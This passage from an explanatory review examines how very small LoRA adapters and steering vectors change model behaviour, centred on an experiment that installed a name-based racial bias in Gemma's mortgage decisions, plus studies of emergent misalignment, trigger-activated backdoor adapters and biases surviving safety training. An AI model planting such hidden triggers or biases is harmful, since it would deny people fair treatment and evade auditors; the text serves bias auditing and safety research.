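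Donoway and colleagues chose their parameters at random. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, tested whether a deliberate choice would do better. They froze the matrix A of a LoRA adapter at its random starting values and trained only some of the entries of B, chosen either at random or because they had the largest gradients on a few trial examples. An entry's gradient measures how much the loss changes when that entry changes slightly. Scoring the entries took less than ten seconds.

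In supervised training, the choice of which entries to train hardly mattered. On a group of instruction-following tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 53.0% to 61.6% with 50,000 random entries and to about 62% with chosen ones, while the full adapter reached 62.4%. The choice mattered much more under reinforcement learning. The same model scored 9.5% on GSM8K before training, 9.8% after training 10,000 random entries, and 64.2% after training 10,000 chosen ones, which was slightly above the full adapter.

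Sehanobish and Lovering explain this by how gradients change between training steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, they measured a similarity between successive gradients of 0.85 in supervised training and −0.03 in reinforcement learning, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Almost any group of parameters moves steadily when the gradients keep pointing the same way. But if their directions are unrelated, most parameters move back and forth and end up near where they started. Only the few whose gradients keep the same sign make progress, and a random choice misses nearly all of them.

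This seems to conflict with the success of TinyLoRA, which uses random matrices under reinforcement learning. Sehanobish and Lovering point out that Morris and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, and in their own tests random placement failed less severely on such models. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Kulkarni and colleagues found that TinyLoRA keeps most of the gain from full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 models, including the 7-billion-parameter version that was only pretrained. A more likely reason is that a random entry of B affects one coordinate of one matrix's output, whereas a TinyLoRA coefficient moves many matrices at once, along directions that were already the strongest in each.

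The entries with the highest scores clustered in the value, output and down projections, in models from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Sehanobish and Lovering describe these as the projections that write to the residual stream. The output projection writes for attention and the down projection for the MLP. The value projection writes through the output projection, with only the weighted sum over tokens in between. A change in any of the three thus reaches the stream directly and predictably. A change in the query or key projection only alters how much attention each token gets, and a change in the gate or up projection must first pass through the MLP's non-linear step.

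The mortgage adapter is on a value projection, which fits this pattern. But Tripathy and Buckmann used a supervised loss, and with supervised training many other places might have worked equally well. The evidence on placement also comes from entries scattered across all the layers, so it cannot show whether one layer is as good as another.

An experiment on emergent misalignment suggests that an adapter's effect can depend on which layer it is in. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. An adapter in just one of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct can cause this. The effect was strong for layers 21 and 41, moderate for layer 31 and almost absent for layer 51. It was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4, and every adapter made the model less coherent.

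Layer 51 is about 80% of the way through that model, and the 37th layer of Gemma is about 77%. Single-layer adapters at these similar depths failed in one case and worked in the other. The models, training data and behaviours also differed, so depth alone is a poor guide to whether a single-layer adapter will work.

### What carries over to a biased decision rule

The 5,888 parameters are about 450 times as many as Morris and colleagues needed for most of the gain in mathematics, and 23 times as many as Tcheng and Zhu used to change a robot arm's behavior. These comparisons make the mortgage result less surprising, and a low parameter count is no reason to assume that a change to a model is harmless.

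Supervised training probably does not need many more parameters than reinforcement learning for a task like Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model, which was trained with supervision. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised training needs more parameters because of the irrelevant details in long worked solutions. The mortgage model has to produce only one letter, so it has no wording or layout to store. Sehanobish and Lovering's finding that supervised gradients are steady also suggests that the mortgage model's rule could be easy to learn with few parameters. Neither study tested a one-letter decision, so this is an inference from their explanations.

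A bigger difference is that an adapter for mathematics can push the model the same way on every problem, towards longer or more careful solutions, while an adapter for a biased rule has to push it on some applications and not on others. Gröger and colleagues reduced trained LoRA adapters to the part that was the same for every input and measured how much of the improvement remained. It was 92% for rules that the base model could already follow, such as returning the last word of a text, and 74% for arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher or a lookup table.

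The adapter has little to add for a rule about names if Gemma already separates Black-associated from White-associated names in a way that can affect its decisions. If the rule is closer to a lookup table of names, the adapter has to store more, and the amount would grow with the number of names.

The studies also measure success differently from an audit. Recovering 95% of an improvement in mathematics is an excellent result, but a biased rule that was 95% complete might still approve one in 20 of the creditworthy applicants it was meant to refuse. Whether that counts as a consistent bias depends on the purpose of the audit. On the curve that Donoway and colleagues found, the last part of the improvement requires the most parameters, so a bias that shows up in the average could need far fewer than one that affects almost every applicant.

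The number of trainable parameters needed for one model does not transfer to another. If Qwen and Llama differ tenfold in how many they need for the same mathematics problems, the number that was enough for Gemma is not a reliable estimate for either.

None of these experiments looked for the smallest adapter that can install a bias based on names. The mortgage experiment gives only an upper bound on that size, for one model, one form and one set of names. Finding the minimum would require training smaller and smaller adapters and testing each one with the same paired-name audit. The answer would still depend on the layer, the matrix and the directions that the trainer fixed in advance.

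## How one adapter in one layer changes a decision

The mortgage adapter consists of two lists of numbers. The first, a, has 3,840 entries, one for each input of the 37th layer's value projection. The second, b, has 2,048 entries, one for each output. (These letters have nothing to do with the two parts of the loss.) The adapter uses a to score each token of the application, and b to change what that token passes on.

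### From the name to the answer

When an application reaches the 37th layer, each of its roughly one hundred tokens has a vector x_j. The adapter multiplies each entry of x_j by the matching entry of a and adds up the results, which gives the token a score:

s_j = a · x_j

The score is large when x_j points in the same direction as a, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The token's value then becomes

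W_V x_j + α s_j b

The first term is what the base model would have computed. The second is a multiple of b, and the constant α scales the adapter.

Attention carries these values to the last token, where the model answers. If w_j is the weight that the last token gives to token j, the last token receives its usual input plus

α (Σ_j w_j s_j) W_O b

The size of this addition depends on a single number, the sum of the scores weighted by attention. The attention weights are the same as in the base model because the adapter doesn't change the query and key projections or any of the first 36 layers. In this layer, the adapter therefore can't make the last token attend more to the name. It can only change what the last token receives from the tokens it already attends to.

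The addition then affects the decision margin in two ways. It stays in the residual stream until the end, where the final matrix converts it directly into higher or lower scores for the two letters. The last 11 layers also take the altered stream as input, which changes their outputs.

The second route can matter a lot. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, trained rank-eight adapters on the query, key and value projections of a small Qwen model and measured how much its predictions depended on each part. They attributed 58% of the effect to the MLP blocks, which had no adapters and so must have been responding to the changed output of attention. Within attention, the value adapters accounted for about 46% of the effect and the query and key adapters for about 27% each. The model had only half a billion parameters and an adapter in every layer, so the proportions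 may differ in Gemma.

The formula simplifies Gemma in several ways. It treats attention as a single head, whereas Gemma splits b into eight pieces, one for each key-value head, and different heads attend to different tokens. The direction of the total addition can therefore vary a little between applications. Gemma also rescales the output of attention before adding it to the stream. The adapter also changes what every token receives, not just the last one, so part of its effect can reach the last token through other tokens in later layers.

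### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose only the last token of the name matters, and the last token of the prompt gives it an attention weight of 0.3. The base model approves both copies of an application with a margin of 1.5. The adapter gives the Black-associated name a score of 1 and the White-associated name a score of 0.05. Each unit of score that reaches the last token of the prompt lowers the margin by 10, counting both routes.

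| | Black-associated name | White-associated name |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before training | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Approval probability before training | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Adapter's score | 1 | 0.05 |
| Amount that arrives (score × 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Change in the margin | −3 | −0.15 |
| Margin after training | −1.5 | 1.35 |
| Approval probability after training | 0.18 | 0.79 |

The model now denies the copy with the Black-associated name and approves the other. With the loss Tripathy and Buckmann used, this pair's contribution falls from 1.70 to 0.21. Nearly all of the remainder comes from the 18% chance that the model still approves the first copy.

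The adapter in this example takes three points off the margin of every applicant with that name, however good their credit. An applicant with a margin of 4 would drop to 1 and still get the loan. The loss penalises every such approval, so training would tend to make the push stronger. But a push twice as strong would also take 0.3 off the margins of applicants with the White-associated name, so one with a margin of 0.2 would be denied. The better the scores separate the two groups, the more selective the rule can be.

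The fixed factor of 10 is also a simplification. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out how changes to an MLP's weights correspond to changes in the activations around it. The correspondence is first-order, so it holds for small changes and becomes less accurate as they grow. A change that turns a firm approval into a firm denial may be too large for a fixed factor to describe well.

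### How the scores can separate the groups

The example assumes that a model can give very different scores to two almost identical applications. Tripathy and Buckmann compared the two groups' vectors at the end of the prompt and found that the average difference was only about 1% of the vectors' size, both in a middle layer and near the end of the model.

Suppose the part shared by the two copies has length 100 and the difference between them has length 1. If a has length 1, it can produce scores of 0.05 and 1 only by picking up 95% of the difference and 1/2,000 of the shared part. This is a strict requirement, but training can adjust all 3,840 entries of a, and the forms are so alike that the shared part probably varies in only a few ways. The difference for a single pair of names may also be larger than the average.

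The adapter doesn't have to pick up the group at the end of the prompt. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) looked for where a language model encodes an applicant's race when it decides on university admissions and job applications. The study swapped part of the activations between two prompts and counted how often the decision changed as a change of race would predict. The rate was 66% at the last token of the name, 85% at the last token of the prompt, and no better than chance at many other positions. In the mortgage form the name comes first, so every later token could in principle contain information about it. The last token also attends to itself, so a high score there could be enough.

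Other rank-one adapters show that training can find a vector that picks out a particular kind of token. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions to reasoning problems, with a rank-one adapter on each matrix. They collected the texts on which each adapter's score was highest and asked another language model what those texts had in common. One adapter responded to the word "Wait", which often comes just before a correction in such solutions, and another to single-letter variables in mathematics.

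Only 22% of the adapters had one clear meaning, about the same share as ordinary neurons in the model. When Ward and colleagues pushed the model along the directions they had found, the results were inconclusive. Their labels describe what the adapters respond to, but not what the adapters cause the model to do.

Because a and b are separate vectors, a can respond to the difference between the names while b points in whatever direction lowers the margin. This may explain how an adapter could work in the 37th layer, even though adding the average difference between the groups in Gemma's late layers hardly changed any decisions. The base model must already encode something that distinguishes the names, but that difference need not already make it more likely to deny a loan.

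*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes ordinary LoRA in the same way, with each row of A as a condition and the matching column of B as a steering vector. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) adds a gate so that only the components with the highest positive scores have any effect. Ordinary LoRA, including the mortgage adapter, has no such gate.

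### Adapters that push every input the same way

Many adapters seem to make little use of this ability to treat inputs differently. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a model of the same family and size as the one in the mortgage experiment. In one task, they trained it to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option in various invented scenarios, without labelling either option as risky. They then tested whether the model could tell that it had become risk-seeking or cautious.

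The adapters had rank 64 and were on the MLP blocks, not on attention. An adapter in a single layer did as well as adapters in all the layers if it was between about layer 20 and layer 30, with the best results around layer 22. In two other tasks, the model had to work out a numerical function from examples of its output, or identify an unnamed city from its distance and direction from other cities. In both, an adapter in one layer did better than adapters in all of them, probably because it was less prone to overfitting.

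Wang and colleagues then examined what the single-layer adapters added to the model. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then compared all 40 vectors. A rank-64 adapter can add vectors in 64 independent directions, but these lay almost along a single line. For the model trained to be cautious, the vocabulary entries closest to that direction included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several other languages.

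To check whether this direction was enough on its own, they removed the adapter and added a fixed vector along it instead. In the function task, this worked about as well as the adapter in early layers, but less consistently. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, without an adapter. In the risk task, they added the vector only at the last token before the answer, and it did at least as well as the adapter.

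This helps explain why rank one can be enough for some habits. But comparing directions would reveal little about the mortgage adapter, because at rank one every vector it adds to the values is a multiple of b. The size of the addition for each applicant is what matters in that case.

Bozoukov and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to prefer risky gambles using only a rank-one adapter on the MLP of layer 19. It scored 1.00 on their test, the same as a rank-32 adapter on every matrix in every layer. For insecure code, the small adapter scored 0.85 and the large one 0.82. The small adapter did worse in a word game in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word, scoring 0.66 against 0.72 for one word and 0.56 against 0.68 for another. They report only the best layer for each task, so these results do not show that every layer would work.

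The score of 1.00 is the share of test answers that matched the habit the model had been trained to have. The training examples were choices between gambles, but in the test the model had to describe itself, for example by saying whether it preferred risk or safety, or by rating its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. The score therefore does not mean that the model always chose the risky gamble. Wang and colleagues also relied on self-description in their risk test.

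A model's self-description can change without its decisions changing. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models and gave them personality questionnaires and games that required them to decide how much risk to take. Steering vectors derived from descriptions of risk-taking people or personality profiles clearly changed self-description in 31 of 40 tests, but clearly changed behaviour in none of 40. Vectors derived from the models' own choices in the games clearly changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had only weak and inconsistent effects on self-description.

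Kocielnik and colleagues used steering vectors, not adapters trained on choices, so their results do not show that the models in the other two studies failed to take risks. But a self-description test is only indirect evidence about how easily a small adapter can change a decision such as a mortgage denial.

More direct evidence comes from investment decisions. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, changed the output of one neuron in each of five open-weight models without changing any weights. A neuron here is one of the thousands of numbers that an MLP computes before its last matrix. They added a constant to the neuron's value at every token, which added a fixed vector to the MLP's output.

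Each model received equal amounts of good and bad news about 427 companies and had to decide whether to buy or sell the shares. In all five models, the balance between buying and selling shifted steadily in one direction as the constant increased. In four of them, changing the constant could move decisions nearly all the way from always selling to always buying. At the moderate settings tested, no score on seven tests of general and financial ability changed by more than 1.6 percentage points.

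Before the change, Qwen3-8B chose to buy about 79% of the time. Setting the constant to make the model neutral lowered this to just under 50% and changed 29.6% of its decisions. The buy rate fell by roughly 29 points, nearly the same as the share of decisions that changed, so almost all the changes must have been from buy to sell, as one would expect from a push that is the same for every company. Park and colleagues state that their method controls the overall tendency to buy or sell and cannot target individual firms or sectors.

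Fine-tuning can also reproduce a fixed push present only in the training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) steered one model with a fixed vector and fine-tuned another on its outputs. Within 1,000 training steps, the second model's activations had shifted in a similar direction. The shift also occurred with full fine-tuning, though less strongly than with LoRA.

### A fixed vector with a conditional effect

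It would be natural to conclude that a fixed vector can only change a model's behaviour in the same way everywhere. Wang and colleagues found an exception. They trained Gemma to take risks when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt and to play safe otherwise. A steering vector that they added at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, was enough to produce this behaviour. It made the right choice on nearly all new examples of the same kind. (The model could not report that it had a trigger, but neither could the one with a LoRA adapter.)

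Their tentative explanation is that the vector changes what the last token attends to in later layers. If the vector v is in the residual stream at the last token, whose own vector is x, then a later layer scores each earlier token j by

(W_Q x + W_Q v) · k_j

where k_j is that token's key. (This leaves out the rescaling that the layer does first.) The extra term, W_Q v · k_j, depends on the token. If the trigger's key matches W_Q v, the last token attends more to the trigger and receives more of its value. Wang and colleagues suggest that this value happens to push the model towards risk. When the trigger is absent, no key matches and there is nothing to receive.

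The extra term changes attention only if it differs between tokens. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), a study of steering through queries, explains that attention depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every token's score leaves it unchanged.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by keeping the steering vector but replacing the last token's queries with those from the unsteered model. When they did this in all the layers, the trigger stopped working, so the changed queries seem to be necessary. They call the evidence preliminary, and it does not establish that the trigger's value already pointed towards risk.

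Steering does not always work through queries. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examined vectors that change whether a model refuses harmful requests. Holding the attention weights at their unsteered levels made little difference, but doing the same with the value vectors greatly weakened the effect. Refusal steering may differ because it does not depend on finding a particular trigger in the prompt.

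### Constant and conditional shifts in the mortgage model

A constant shift adds the same amount for every applicant, while a conditional shift adds more for some than for others. A constant shift can make a model take more risks with everyone or approve fewer loans overall. But it cannot make a model single out one group for denial unless later layers make its effect differ between applicants.

Gemma's margins for the two groups were almost equal before training. Subtracting three points from every margin would make Gemma much stricter, but both copies of nearly every application would still get the same decision, so the approval gap would stay close to zero. Outside a paired-name audit, a constant shift could still harm one group more if more of its members had margins just above zero. The audit would miss this because it compares applicants with identical finances.

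The mortgage model's behaviour depends on the name, since nothing else differs between the two copies of the form, but it is unclear where in the model this dependence arises. The name could change the weighted sum of the scores, either by changing the scores themselves or by changing how much attention the last token gives to each part of the form. If the sum is the same for both copies, the last 11 layers must respond differently to the same addition, as in the trigger experiment.

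Attention in the 37th layer cannot create the condition if every token has the same score, because the attention weights add up to one and the weighted sum of equal scores is that same score. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) makes the general point that a vector added equally at every token passes through attention unaffected by the weights.

Adapters trained to respond to a trigger offer some evidence that the scores themselves can reflect whether a condition is met. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov and colleagues (2026) examined 75 adapters that made a model refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones or insert negative remarks when a secret trigger was present. They used a measure that combined the size of an adapter's scores with how concentrated those scores were on a few tokens. For every adapter, this measure was higher with the trigger than without it, typically by a factor of 1.78.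 But most of the triggers were fixed words or phrases, which are presumably easier to recognise than a feature shared by a group of names.

| Study | What the researchers added | Same for every input? | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, risk task | Trained vector at the last token | Yes | Self-description |
| Bozoukov and colleagues | Rank-one adapter in one MLP | Not necessarily, but a fixed vector worked as well | Self-description |
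| Park and colleagues | Constant in one neuron at every token | Yes | Decisions to buy or sell |
| Wang and colleagues, trigger task | Trained vector at the last token | Yes | Choices with and without a trigger |
| Obidov and colleagues | Adapters trained to respond to a trigger | No | Adapter scores with and without a trigger |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Rank-one adapter on one value projection | Unknown | Loan approvals by name |

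The first three rows make it plausible that a very small change can alter a general tendency, but they provide no evidence that it can single out a group. The trigger experiments are closer to the mortgage case, but they used different kinds of adapters and much simpler conditions.

Tripathy and Buckmann report their adapter's effect on approval rates but don't explain the mechanism, and no one else appears to have published an analysis of it. Anyone with the trained adapter could record the weighted sum of the scores for both copies of each application, then fix it at the average over all applicants and repeat the audit. If the approval gap disappeared, variation in the sum would be causing it. If the gap remained, the later layers would be producing it. If the scores alone separated the groups, an auditor could also use them to rank thousands of other names by how strongly the adapter responds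 to each.

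## How to tell whether the bias was already in the model

On the suppression reading, which Tripathy and Buckmann favor, Gemma had a racial bias before they trained it, its safety training kept the bias out of its decisions, and the adapter let the bias affect them. On the new-rule reading, Gemma merely represented Black-associated and White-associated names differently, and training the adapter attached a rule to that difference.

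The distinction matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model. If the bias was already there and safety training only suppresses it, fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose might weaken that suppression and accidentally bring the bias back. If the bias is a new rule, someone has to train it into the model, either deliberately or by using biased data.

Both readings assume that Gemma distinguishes the two groups of names. The suppression reading also assumes that Gemma links Black-associated names with denial and that safety training stopped this link from affecting decisions. Most of the evidence bears on only one of these claims.

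### Evidence from steering

Tripathy and Buckmann used the average difference between the two groups as their steering vector. Its length grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They conclude that Gemma amplifies the racial difference and suppresses it only at the end, as a kind of fail-safe.

The difference was about 1% of the size of the vectors at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it mostly grew along with everything else in the residual stream. Gemma rescales the stream after its last layer. Hugging Face's software usually records the last vector after that step, and if it did so here, the rescaling could explain much of the final drop.

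Steering gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether the difference can change a decision. Tripathy and Buckmann took the 32 approved applicants with White-associated names from their sample of 100 pairs and pushed the model's activations towards the "Black" side, one layer at a time. The strongest push turned almost all 32 approvals into denials in layers 18 to 24, but changed few in early and late layers.

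The strongest push was 40 times the average difference between the groups, or about 40% as long as the vector it was added to. Changing a name is unlikely to move Gemma's activations nearly that far, so the experiment shows how Gemma responds to an extreme version of the difference. It doesn't show that the ordinary difference favours denial while something else in the model counteracts this effect.

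Tripathy and Buckmann also took the difference from late layers and added it at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 turned all 32 approvals into denials at a strength of only 10. The late difference is therefore not just noise, even though adding it in the late layers had little effect. They conclude that Gemma keeps the racial information but learns not to use it in those layers.

But the late vector is also longer. If the early vector, from layer 24, is less than a quarter as long as the late one, then adding the late vector at strength 10 changes the activations more than adding the early one at strength 40. The late vector also probably contains much of the early one, so it is not surprising that it still works at layer 24.

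As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter, both in absolute terms and relative to the activations, and flipped far fewer approvals. Gemma evidently separates the two racial groups more than it separates names within a group, which both readings assume. The effect on decisions is harder to interpret, because a shorter vector changes the activations less at the same strength setting. They don't report a placebo test with the vectors scaled to equal length.

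Steering in the opposite direction did little. A simple link between Black-associated names and denial would predict some of this. If a push towards the "White" side raises the decision margin, approved applicants with Black-associated names should stay approved. That push is the same size as the one towards the "Black" side, so if it causes no denials, that would also suggest that the direction of the push matters and not only its size.

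Surprisingly, the push towards the "White" side rarely turned denials of applicants with Black-associated names into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann take this as a sign that the latent bias works in only one direction. The starting margins could also explain it. Many denied applicants had poor credit, and their margins may have been so far below zero that even a large increase left them denied. Comparing changes in the margin instead of counting flipped decisions would show which explanation is right.

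### Evidence from prompts and from other models

Tripathy and Buckmann also brought out a bias with prompts alone, without the artificial activations that steering uses. They had another language model rewrite the underwriter's instructions over several rounds, keeping the versions that most lowered approvals for Black-associated names while leaving approvals for White-associated names about the same. They ran this search four times and tested the best prompt from each run on 500 new pairs.

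| Run | Approved, White-associated names | Approved, Black-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% |

None of the prompts mentioned race. The two most effective ones instructed Gemma to consider the applicant's name and location, but did not specify which names to treat as higher risk. That association must have come from Gemma itself, which is probably the best evidence that the model already links Black-associated names with credit risk.

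But the search selected for prompts that hurt this group. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report a search for prompts that hurt applicants with White-associated names, so it is unclear whether that would have been harder. And if a model judges names when someone asks it to, it may be using what it has learned about how lenders have treated people, and doesn't necessarily have a hidden bias the rest of the time.

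Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also separated the groups internally, but its asymmetry was the opposite of Gemma's. Steering had the most effect on applicants with Black-associated names, and in later layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave no reliable flips.

If all three models had learned the same prejudice from similar text and safety training had merely covered it up, steering should affect them similarly. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the way models suppress the difference varies. That's possible, but it makes the suppression explanation harder to test, because almost any pattern of steering results would fit it.

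### Evidence for a new rule

The training loss would have pushed even an unprejudiced model to refuse applicants with Black-associated names, as long as the model could distinguish the names. The adapter's success is therefore expected whether or not the bias was already in the model.

There is also no record of Gemma discriminating before its safety training. The pretrained-only version approved every application, but it could still have been biased if its decision margins were lower for Black-associated names while staying above zero for everyone. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report those margins, and they acknowledge in their limitations that the role of instruction tuning "remains unclear".

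The adapter's position is also a problem for the suppression reading. The adapter sits well after the layers where steering worked, and steering failed in late layers. A proportionally weaker push doesn't explain that failure, because the racial difference was about 1% of the activations there as well. If the adapter had simply strengthened this difference, it should have failed too.

Gemma may have largely computed its decision by the 37th layer, so that the remaining layers no longer combine the name with the credit information. Adding more of the racial difference would then have no effect. The adapter could still work because it can write in a different direction from the one it reads, and its effect would then be a new rule.

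The suppression reading can also explain the position. Parts of the middle layers may link Black-associated names with denial and leave a trace of that link in the residual stream, which later layers don't use. The adapter could have made that trace affect the decision. Both explanations are speculative. Researchers could start testing them by measuring how much of the adapter's effect goes directly to the scores of the two letters and how much passes through the last 11 layers.

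Results from a hiring experiment also fit poorly with a hidden bias against Black applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models, including Gemma-3, which job candidates to interview. With short prompts, the models treated Black and White candidates about equally. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The differences favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men in every model they tested.

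The observed bias is the opposite of what one would expect if Gemma's fairness masked a prejudice against Black people. Safety training might instead have overcorrected, leaving two opposing tendencies that cancel out in a simple test. The model's bias may also differ between hiring and lending. A model that treats two groups equally in one test may favour either of them in another.

### Does safety training remove bias or hide it?

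The suppression reading would be more plausible if safety training usually left biases in place. Several studies have looked for biases that survive it, mostly outside lending.

In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) measured bias before training, a step missing from the mortgage experiment. They gave three open-weight models sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and counted how often the continuation made the person a woman or a man. Scores range from −1 (always a man) to 1 (always a woman). They then trained a low-rank adapter on more than 12,000 examples to reduce the bias. For electricians, Llama's score went from −0.90 to −0.17.

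Inside Llama, the difference between stereotypically female and male jobs shrank but remained larger than the differences along random directions. When Bouchouchi and colleagues told the tuned models to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, the bias returned to about its original level or higher. Removing the gender direction from Llama's activations then cut their measure of bias across professions from 0.39 to 0.11.

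Bias that appears when a model is told to imitate the 1950s is weak evidence of a hidden bias, since an unbiased model could follow that instruction by drawing on historical knowledge. Bedtime stories gave more convincing evidence because Llama showed the bias in them without such an instruction. Fine-tuning had not reduced the bias at all in these longer texts, though it had changed how Llama completed short sentences about the same professions.

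*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) also compared models before and after instruction tuning. When a worker's gender was unclear, models represented some occupations as female internally but answered "male" if forced to choose. The pretrained-only models already had this asymmetry, and instruction tuning made it stronger.

Safety training can reduce the bias a model states openly while increasing the bias in its word associations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained-only version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which was also trained to be helpful and to avoid harmful or biased answers. When they asked directly whether the model agreed with negative associations about Black people, biased answers fell from 49.6% in the pretrained-only version to 8.1% in the aligned one. When they asked it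 to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the share of pairings that linked "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no bias.

Their explanation is that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colours unless the context is clearly about race, so its safeguards against racial bias do not take effect. When names clearly suggested a race, the aligned model linked the Black-associated name with the negative word only 38.5% of the time. This fits the mortgage results, where names are a clear cue and Gemma treated the groups equally. It might also help explain why Llama-3.1 passed an audit that used names but denied more applications when only neighbourhood data suggested applicants' ethnicity.

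Sun and colleagues then reduced the bias by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct with low-rank adapters on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race. With adapters in the first 20 layers, the share of negative pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.3%. Adapters in the last 12 layers lowered it only to 58.7% and made the model fail more often to give a clear answer.

None of the examples was a word-pairing task, so the training probably worked by activating safeguards the model already had. But many of the example answers discussed racial disparities, and the tuned model also began to mention race in its word-pairing answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a style the model learned from the examples.

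Refusals can also make a model look fairer than it is. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven models on seven kinds of task, covering nine types of bias, including race, caste and gender. When openly asked to choose between groups, the models refused 16.1% of the time, but 98% of the answers they gave were stereotypical. On sentence completions, they refused 9.7% of the time, and 81.5% of their answers were stereotypical. *Silenced Biases* similarly criticizes fairness tests that count a refusal as a fair answer.

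Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training redirects bias without removing it. But they did not test the models before safety training, so they cannot show what it changed. Their explanation also doesn't apply to the mortgage audit, where Gemma could not refuse because it could answer only A or B, and it still treated the groups equally.

Research on a different weakness suggests a third possibility, that ordinary training switches on something already in the model. Language models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traced this to a few attention heads. In three models, resetting eight heads to the state they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

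Those heads seem to predate alignment. Copying their query and output weights from the pretrained-only model into the aligned model barely changed how often it followed hints. The pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B rarely followed hints in chat format, but after fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing a hint, it followed them at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples.

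Some of the same researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the pretrained-only Llama changed a correct answer because of a hint in only 11 cases, compared with about 5,950 for the aligned version. The later study attributes the low count to chat format, in which pretrained-only models rarely answer correctly and so have few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, most of them follow hints readily.

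The same problem could affect the pretrained-only Gemma. It may have approved every application only because it could not handle the form, and a plain-text version with a few solved examples might give a very different result.

There is fairly good evidence, mainly from the prompt search and the steering, that Gemma links Black-associated names with credit risk. The evidence that safety training suppressed this link is much weaker, because Tripathy and Buckmann did not measure the link in the pretrained-only Gemma with a prompt that model can handle. Their results also don't show that the adapter used the link.

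### Measuring how much the training taught

Researchers call it elicitation when training brings out what a model already holds, and teaching when it adds something new. *Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes them by how much information the model has to absorb. Its measure is called excess description length, or EDL. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it as

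EDL = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n) − nL

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The loss, measured in bits, is 1 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 50% and close to 0 when that probability is close to 100%.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people who have the same untrained model and the same inputs, but only one has the labels. That person sends the labels one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress them, and after each label both people train their copies in the same way. The sum of the losses is the length of the whole message, and nL is the length of the message that would be needed to send the same number of new labels using the finished model. The difference between these lengths is the amount of useful information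 that has moved from the labels into the parameters.

Suppose that a model sees 500 examples with yes-or-no labels. These invented figures show how EDL differs between three cases:

| Case | Loss during training | Final loss on new examples | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 1 bit for the first 10 examples, then 0.1 | 0.1 bits | 9 bits |
| Teaching | 1 bit for the first 300 examples, then 0.1 | 0.1 bits | 270 bits |
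| Random labels | 1 bit throughout | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Elicitation and teaching reach the same final accuracy, but the amount learned differs thirtyfold. With random labels, the model can learn nothing that helps with new examples, so the EDL is zero however long training lasts.

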